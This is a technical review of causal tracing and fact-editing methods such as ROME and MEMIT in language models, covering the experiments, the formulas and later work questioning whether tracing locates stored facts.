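1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" as usual, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the other words alone. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.
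3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. Everything after that point runs normally.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect measures how much damage the noise does:

$$\mathrm{TE}=P[o]-P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of the state $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ and layer $l$, measures how much of the damage its clean value repairs:

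$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{*,\ \mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o]-P_*[o]$$

In the Space Needle example from Hase and colleagues, the total effect is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. The restored probabilities in this table are invented, except for the last row, which follows from the method:

| Restored state | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Need", layer 15 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1% |
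| "le", layer 15 | 0.470 | 0.469 | 51% |
| "city", layer 15 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0% |
| "of", last layer | 0.923 | 0.922 | 100% |

A full trace of this prompt in GPT-2 XL restores 9 × 48 = 432 states, one at a time. Meng and colleagues repeated this with ten noise samples per prompt.

The noise has to be strong. With noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect was so small that the researchers could hardly measure how much restoring any state helped. Other kinds of strong noise gave smaller effects with a similar pattern, and so did corrupting both the subject and the word after it.

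### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts for which GPT-2 XL's continuation contained the right object before any other capitalized word. The correct object had an average probability of only 27.0% even in the clean run, and 8.47% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two groups of states had large indirect effects. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the model is about to give its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the total effect. When the researchers chose the best layer separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%, a recovery of about 11 points.

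A state in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so Meng and colleagues next restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of one layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the effect of feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17, while the effect of attention reached only 1.6 points. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, peaking around layer 32.

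From this they proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall facts by responding to the completed name and adding properties of the subject to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. They tested their account of recall by editing the weights of one middle layer. But Hase and colleagues later found that tracing does not predict which layers are best to edit.

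Meng and colleagues also published exceptions to these averages. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive states were at "Windows", not at "Player". The model's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on "Electric". In a prompt about the instrument a little-known person played, no group of feed-forward layers within the name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict the piano from the word "performing". The last token of a name matters most when only the whole name identifies the subject.

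### Severing the feed-forward layers

A state can have a large indirect effect for two reasons. It may already contain the information the model needs for its answer, or it may contain only the clean name, which later layers still have to use to retrieve that information. Meng and colleagues separated these cases by restoring a state while preventing the feed-forward layers at the same token from responding to it.

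They first recorded the outputs of these layers in the corrupted run. They then restored the clean state at layer $l$, as before, but held every later feed-forward output at that token at its corrupted value:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\mathrm{severed}}=P_{*,\ \mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)},\ m_i^{(k)}=m_{i*}^{(k)}\ \mathrm{for}\ k>l}\,[o]-P_*[o]$$

Here $m_{i*}^{(k)}$ is the output of feed-forward layer $k$ in the corrupted run. Suppose restoring "le" at layer 5 has an indirect effect of 0.30, which falls to 0.02 after severing. Then the state at layer 5 is useful only because later feed-forward layers process it. If the effect at layer 25 falls only from 0.40 to 0.38, the state at layer 25 already contains what those layers would have supplied.

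GPT-2 XL showed this transition. States in the lowest layers lost their effect when the researchers severed the feed-forward layers, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention in the same way produced no such transition. This contrast is better evidence than the 6.6-point peak alone that the middle feed-forward layers compute something needed to produce the answer.

The test severs all the later feed-forward layers at a token together, so it can't show which one is responsible for the effect. The frozen outputs also keep adding what the layers computed from the noisy name, so some of the drop in the effect may come from this interference rather than from the missing computation.

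### Noise or another subject

The corrupted run determines what a trace can find. Noise is an unusual form of corruption because it creates embeddings that no text produces. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapping the subject for another of the same kind and length, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

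One study built 145 pairs of prompts from the facts of Meng and colleagues and restored windows of five feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when noise corrupted the subject, but the peak hardly stood out when another subject replaced it. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

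In the swapped run, the prompt still names a famous landmark and the model still retrieves a city, so restoration only has to change which landmark it is. Noise may also remove the information that the subject is a landmark. Part of the peak under noise could therefore reflect general information about the subject rather than the particular fact.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise also disrupts the model's normal operation, and they found some evidence for this in a different task. In this task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that a few attention heads, the components that work in parallel within an attention layer, copy the correct name to the end. In clean runs, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. After noise was added to the second "John", they gave the two names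 almost equal attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The researchers then restored the heads that normally send the copying heads information about which name not to copy. This brought back the model's full preference for the right answer when they had corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, but only about half of it when they had used noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to remove.

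Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where a suitable pair exists, but they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the subject with a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible, and reports that this locates the relevant components more precisely than noise does.

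Researchers also have to choose which words to corrupt. *PRISM Edit* (2026) corrupts the subject and the date separately to trace facts that change over time. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) traced questions with several right answers, where the model has to recall a new answer and avoid those it has already given. It found early feed-forward effects at the subject when it added noise to the subject, and at the previous answers when it added noise to those. Tracing therefore finds an early feed-forward site at the subject partly because the subject was corrupted. Early feed-forward layers may process any informative word in a similar way.

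### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects as changes in probability. The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer (such as "Paris") minus that of a chosen wrong answer (such as "Rome").

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure affects which token appears to matter. For each measure, they summed the feed-forward effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

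| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, restoring the middle tokens had more total effect than restoring the last one. The softmax function probably explains part of the gap. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%, but raises a probability of 30% to 76%. A restoration that helps the right answer therefore barely changes its probability if the answer is still far from being the top prediction.

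Components that work against the right answer are also harder to find when effects are measured by probability. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, no restoration can lower it by more than 0.03. In the task with John and Mary, two heads are known to push the model away from the right name. Measuring probability revealed only one of them, while measuring logit difference revealed both. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise all names equally. However, the result depends on which wrong answer the researcher chose.

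### Ten layers or one

The 6.6-point peak comes from restoring ten layers together. If the layers contributed independently, the effect of restoring them together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this by corrupting the input with noise and measuring the probability of the answer, as in the original experiment. For windows of three, five and ten feed-forward layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak near layer 15.

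They suggest two explanations. The restored layers may perform a step together that none can perform alone. Restoring a whole window also blocks corrupted information that would otherwise pass through the layers in between. Either way, the peak describes a group of layers and does not show that layer 17, the centre of the best window, stores more facts than its neighbours.

### Backups and overdetermined answers

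Any method that changes one component at a time can mislead when several components do the same job. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by a simple counterfactual test neither throw caused the break. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. In a related case, preemption, the second cause takes effect only when the first fails, as with attention heads that take over when researchers ablate others.

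Causal tracing can detect such duplicates, which ablation misses, but it can miss components that only work together, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. Mueller therefore recommends using both kinds of intervention and searching over sets of components where possible.

Mueller also warns that causal dependence isn't always transitive. A state at layer 3 may affect the state at layer 15, which affects the answer, yet changing the layer 3 state may leave the answer unchanged because another path compensates. A weak effect at an early layer therefore doesn't show that the layer contributes nothing.

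How much this matters depends on how redundant real models are. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Later evidence shows considerable redundancy among whole layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examined 2,000 facts in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

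The first step was to find the layer after which the subject's tokens need no more processing. Each test copied one layer's output at those tokens into all later layers and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The earliest layer at which it did was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Later tokens could still attend to the copied output and process it further, so the answer may not have been explicit at that depth.

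Next, they searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", only the chosen layers processed Merkel's name, while the others received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", the other layers did not need to process Merkel's name. The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding. In Qwen, 79% of the paths skipped at least one layer.

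When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue to the top of the model, they found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. The researchers don't know whether the models use these paths in ordinary runs, and each layer in the experiment includes both attention and feed-forward parts. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer. They fit better with the broad peak that Meng and colleagues found, if many layers contribute and some can replace others.

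### Facts and grammar without two clear sites

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned how consistently the division between early feed-forward layers and late attention layers holds. They reproduced the average result for facts but also found a weaker feed-forward effect at the late site. Many individual facts did not show two distinct sites. In one trace that Meng and colleagues had published, feed-forward layers mattered at both sites.

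Niu and colleagues then traced grammatical agreement with the same settings. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "those horses", the pattern of early feed-forward and late attention effects disappeared. For agreement between a subject and its verb, feed-forward effects peaked at layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at about layer 25.

They conclude that the original account oversimplifies the division of labour, and their traces support this for individual facts. But their results on grammar can also be read in favour of the original account. If noise produced an early feed-forward peak in every task, the peak should have appeared for grammatical agreement too. Its absence suggests that the early site reflects something about recalling facts, or at least about identifying a named subject.

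### Does the middle-layer peak hold in newer models?

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, though attention in the first layers mattered more in these models than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the words of a name more quickly.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest later comparison in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tracing 100 facts in each of 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Early feed-forward layers had the largest effects at the last subject token in most GPT models and the Llama models. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models derived from it, early attention layers also had large effects. Choe and colleagues concluded that the Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention.

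Their own severing test supports the opposite conclusion. In it, they severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Severing feed-forward layers | Severing attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |

Choe and colleagues say the effect of attention is small because information can take another route when one attention layer is severed. They rely instead on a third test, in which they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens for a subject resembled words from Wikipedia passages about it. In Qwen models, removing early attention clearly reduced this number. But early attention also brings "Space" to the position of "le". Without it, the model may fail to identify the Space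 Needle, wherever it stores the fact about Seattle, so the Qwen results show that early attention is important for recall but not that it holds the facts.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the same secondary role for early attention in Qwen2.5-7B. The main early site was still in feed-forward layers at the last subject token, both in that model and in LLaMA-3-8B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked text. To compare models with different levels of confidence, the study divided each indirect effect by the total effect. The peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts to which both kinds of model gave similar probabilities.

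One of those diffusion models, LLaDA-8B, also shows why it matters to trace feed-forward and attention outputs separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored different sets of its layers on 550 facts. Restoring whole layers recovered between 95% and 101% of the effect for every set. That result alone would suggest that either the early or the late peak is enough. Restoring only feed-forward outputs recovered 92% from the early peak and 97% from all layers. Restoring only attention outputs never recovered more than 39%.

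The exact depth varies with the model and the kind of knowledge. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the severing test on Gemma-2-2B and found that the gap between feed-forward and attention layers was widest at layers 3 to 10. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules expressed as formulas, descriptions in words and particular instances. The last subject token mattered most for all three, but its effect peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions than for instances.

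| Model | Layers | Strongest effects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Window centred on 17 | Meng and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 3–10 | *Circuit-Diff* |
| GPT-J | 28 | 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, 13–15 for instances | *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | About 3–5 and 12–14 | the same |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 7–9 and 15–16 | the same |

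These figures come from different measurements, so small differences between rows mean little. Together they support a site in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token better than one strictly in the middle layers. None of these replications used a model released in 2026.

The early site can also be absent when the subject comes from an image instead of a name. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. It found an early and a late site in every language model tested, with both attention and feed-forward layers active at each. It also tested LLaVA-style models, which convert an image into vectors and pass them to a language model. When the subject came from an image, only the late site was active, even though the underlying language model used the early one for text.

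In a mixture-of-experts model, the output of a feed-forward layer combines the outputs of several experts, so causal tracing has to examine individual experts as well as layers. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models by adding noise to the subject and measuring the logit difference. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and 128 others to test it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 of 48 helped most. A single expert accounted for 51% of that layer's effect. Its contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's output from a different fact did not help.

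The result was different in Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts. In layer 19, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected helped less than other active experts, but the pair that the router selected worked better than other pairs. Restoring a whole layer can therefore succeed even if no single expert holds the fact. Lu and colleagues made all these changes at the last token of the prompt, so they tested only the late site, and particular experts may or may not be responsible for the early one.

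## Editing a fact as a test of where it is stored

Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing, which examines only activations, and then ran a test that changes the weights. If a middle feed-forward layer links the Space Needle to Seattle, changing that link to Paris should make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, however the prompt is worded, without changing its answers about other landmarks. They treat $W_{\text{out}}$ as a linear associative memory in which a key is a subject's whole pattern of neuron activations. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), writes a new key and value into that memory.

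### Choosing the key and the value

The key $k_*$ comes from the activations at the last token of the subject, which is "le" in "Space Needle". Those activations also depend on the preceding words, so Meng and colleagues let the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, place the subject after each one, and average the activations.

Gradient descent searches for a value $v_*$ that gives "Paris" a high probability when it replaces the layer's output at "le". A second term in the loss penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The weights don't change during this search.

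The value is therefore whatever vector produces the desired answer. Such a vector may exist at any layer from which information can still reach the end of the prompt, so finding one doesn't show that the layer originally supplied "Seattle".

### The rank-one update

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. The edit should disturb these as little as possible while storing the new pair exactly:

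$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K-V\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_*=v_*$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training left the original matrix $W$ at the least-squares solution, so that $WC=VK^{\top}$, where $C=KK^{\top}$. At the constrained minimum, the gradient of the error has to be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, which means that $(\hat WK-V)K^{\top}=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Substituting $WC$ for $VK^{\top}$ gives $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore

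$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ follows from the constraint. The stored keys are unknown, so the researchers estimate $C$ from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

A two-dimensional case shows what the update does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, and let the two entries of the output be the scores of "Seattle" and "Paris". The Space Needle has the key $k_*=(1,0)$, so the layer returns (1, 0) and "Seattle" wins. To move the Space Needle to Paris, set $v_*=(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda=(-1,1)$ and

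$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0.8, 0.6), more overlap | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

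The edit unintentionally changed the location the model gives for the subject in the last row from Seattle to Paris. The edit shifts every key's output along the same vector $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on that key's overlap with the edited key.

The matrix $C^{-1}$ reduces this damage by making the update smaller along directions that many stored keys share. Suppose $k_*=(1,1)$ and the stored keys use the first coordinate much more heavily, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_*=(1/9,\,1)$. A subject with the key $(1,0)$ receives 10% of the change, and one with the key $(0,1)$ receives 90%. If $C$ were the identity matrix, each would receive 50%.

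### ROME's results

To test edits that couldn't succeed by chance, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that models mostly consider unlikely. They counted an edit as effective if the model then gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. They also measured this in paraphrases, and checked ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true object should still win. These are the percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately:

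| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to predict edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. In GPT-J it scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. The last score is for neighbours, of which the unedited model got 83.0% right. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, much as before. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted facts than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

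Successful edits alone are weak evidence of where a fact is stored, so Meng and colleagues also repeated ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best at the 18th layer, close to the peak that causal tracing had found. Edits to late attention layers made the model repeat the new statement without generalizing it. Meng and colleagues took the agreement between editing and tracing as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store facts. But both results are averages, so they don't show whether the layer where tracing places a particular fact is also the best layer for editing that fact.

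### Thousands of edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts. Their editor, MEMIT, replaces the exact constraint with a compromise between old and new pairs. If $K_1$ contains the new keys and $R$ the differences between the desired and the current outputs, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

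where $C_0$ represents the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how much the old memories count. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ as the identity, the Space Needle's output would become (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the cities. A smaller $C_0$ would bring it closer to Paris.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, the researchers chose layers 3 to 8, where severing the feed-forward layers had the largest effect. MEMIT first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if placed in the residual stream at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies one-sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one, layer 4 supplies one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

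After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, using true facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer for only 21.0% of the edited prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. MEMIT's success shows that the layers have room for many new associations, but it is weaker evidence of where the old ones were stored, because the method assumes that any layer in the range can carry part of any fact.

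### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

Hase and colleagues checked, fact by fact, whether tracing results are linked to editing success. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one by restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. For many facts, restoration had its strongest effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing these facts at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, should work less well.

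They measured an edit's success with the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false object's probability divided by the largest possible increase:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 99% scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

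| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points. Editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact works better than choosing a layer from each fact's trace.

However, ROME's rewrite score averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so edits of different facts at the same layer hardly differed in success, which left little variation to explain. The last layer alone may account for much of the 94.7%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts. They also reached it for GPT-2 XL, for facts from zsRE, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

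### Four other editing problems

Tracing and editing are also different tasks. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and recovers the true answer, while an ordinary edit starts from a clean subject and inserts a false answer. Hase and colleagues used four variants of the editing problem to bring the two tasks closer together in steps. In their example, the model is prompted for the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located and should answer "Spain".

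| Problem | Subject | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection, the usual problem | Clean | Raise a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Raise the answer that the model gave under noise |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Lower "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Raise "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Raise "Spain" |

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and two kinds of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five adjacent layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect didn't even help with erasing a fact, where knowing where the fact is stored would seem most useful.

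Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed the clearest relation, with the tracing effect adding about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. Comparing the variants suggests that the noisy subject is the reason, since changing the target answer made little difference, and neither did lowering an answer instead of raising it. With noise, the edited layer has to supply information that the model can no longer get from the name, as a restored activation does in tracing. When the subject is clean, the name is available at every layer, so an edit can attach a new answer to it almost anywhere.

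### What else changes when a fact changes

Paraphrases test whether an edit survives a change of wording, but an edit that passes often fails to change other facts that follow from it. One test of this is portability, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. For example, after an edit that changes the engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer for the city where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. According to Niu and colleagues, editing methods that succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases succeeded on only about 50% of such questions.

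Niu and colleagues added two tests. The first, symmetry, checks whether an edit still holds when the statement is reversed. After they used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The second test replaces words with synonyms. After an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. On larger sets of facts, ROME changed the edited statement in at least 96% of cases in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but did much worse on the symmetry and synonym tests.

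They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. But the failures are weaker evidence against the edited location than they seem. The rank-one formula changes the output for a subject only to the extent that the subject's key overlaps with the edited key, and "Canada" and "Ottawa" may have very different keys. If the model stores each direction of a fact under its own subject, an edit in the right place would still fail the symmetry test. Meng and colleagues had already noted that changing the reversed statement requires a second edit. The tests show that the edited association is narrow, but the original association may have been just as narrow.

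Other failures suggest that the edit adds something cruder than a fact, perhaps a stronger link from a name to a word. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives the example of the actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue a model correctly gives as French. The researchers edited the model with either "is English" or "is not English", then prompted it with either "is" or "is not". The model tended to answer "English" in all four combinations. If the edit had stored a fact, the model would not have treated a statement and its denial alike.

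The researchers edited the model with "is English" or "is not English", then prompted it with "is" or "is not". The model tended to answer "English" in all four combinations. This is what we would expect if the edit strengthened a path from the name to a word rather than storing a proposition, since an edit that stored a proposition would treat a statement and its denial differently.

Editing also works on things that aren't facts. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model made the same error in other sentences about the authors, but still used the correct verb with "the pilots". If the same method can change a fact or break a grammar rule for one phrase, a successful edit doesn't show that the model has a special store of facts.

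### Overriding a fact without removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at layer 6 could outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. They conclude that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They acknowledge a difficulty with this idea, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite one that swapping them does great damage.

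*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports one part of this account, reporting that edited models still encode the original facts. The researchers trained a sparse mask, which switches off a small part of the model, on a limited set of edits, and it also recovered the original answers for edited facts outside that set. They attribute the edits' success to excessive attention to the edited subject, which keeps the model from giving the old answer. ROME edits also succeeded less often when the mask was already in place. A shared mechanism would be hard to explain if each edit replaced one fact at its own storage site.

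*Circuit-Diff* examines an edited model using a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that approximates the feed-forward layers with more interpretable units. Piotrowski and Hanna had released this transcoder in 2025 for the unedited Gemma-2-2B. After a MEMIT edit, its units accounted for much less of the computation on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, where the median score fell by about 0.3. The score barely changed on neighbouring facts. The edit therefore seems to produce activity that the original model's units don't describe well, which fits an override better than a simple replacement of one city with another. But the transcoder is only an approximation, and the drop may partly reflect its limits on unfamiliar activations.

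Hase and colleagues themselves offer another reply to their finding, which is that tracing measures states while editing changes weights. Tracing shows where the model carries the information, whichever layers supplied it, and editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. On this view the two results don't conflict, and tracing can still be right about the states. But if the methods test different things, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found, although Meng and colleagues had used it that way.

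### Optimized edits at random places

An edit at the suspected location is informative only if the same edit fails elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this for truthfulness. An earlier study used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, and found that editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16.

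They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimized for each set of heads by training on pairs of true and false answers. The chosen heads no longer outperformed random ones. Both worked about equally well and came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were also that effective, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

The original difference between chosen and random heads came from a weak edit, not from where the model represents truthfulness. The experiment tests attention heads and a general tendency to be truthful, so it isn't direct evidence about facts in feed-forward layers. But ROME also optimizes the value it writes, and it works at nearly every layer of GPT-J. An optimized edit may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, a problem that also affects patching along single directions.

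### Choosing a layer in newer models

Many editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces each model and edits the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects peaked at layer 4. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* uses tracing to split a rule's update into two edits, one to earlier layers for the rule's formulas and descriptions and one to later layers for its instances.

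Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much choosing a layer for each fact could improve editing. They edited every fact at every layer with a variant of ROME and recorded the best result for each fact. They compared these results with those from the best single layer for the whole dataset and from the layer that tracing selected.

| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
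|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

The first column gives the upper limit for any method that picks one layer per fact. Such a method could beat the best single layer by at most 1.3 points on CounterFact, and by at most 6 to 8 points on WikiBio, which has longer texts. The best layers differed between models but were similar across datasets, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer matters far more than the individual fact.

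Datta and colleagues also propose a faster way to find a good layer to edit. For each layer, they compute two gradients, one for making the old answer more likely and one for making the new answer more likely. They choose the layer where the dot product of the two, summed over a sample of facts, is largest. Although this method involves no claim about where facts are stored, it got a better overall score than tracing in all but one case in tests on GPT-2 XL with three editors and four datasets. The average gain was only about 2%. Tracing did better than picking layers at random, so it provides some information about where to edit.

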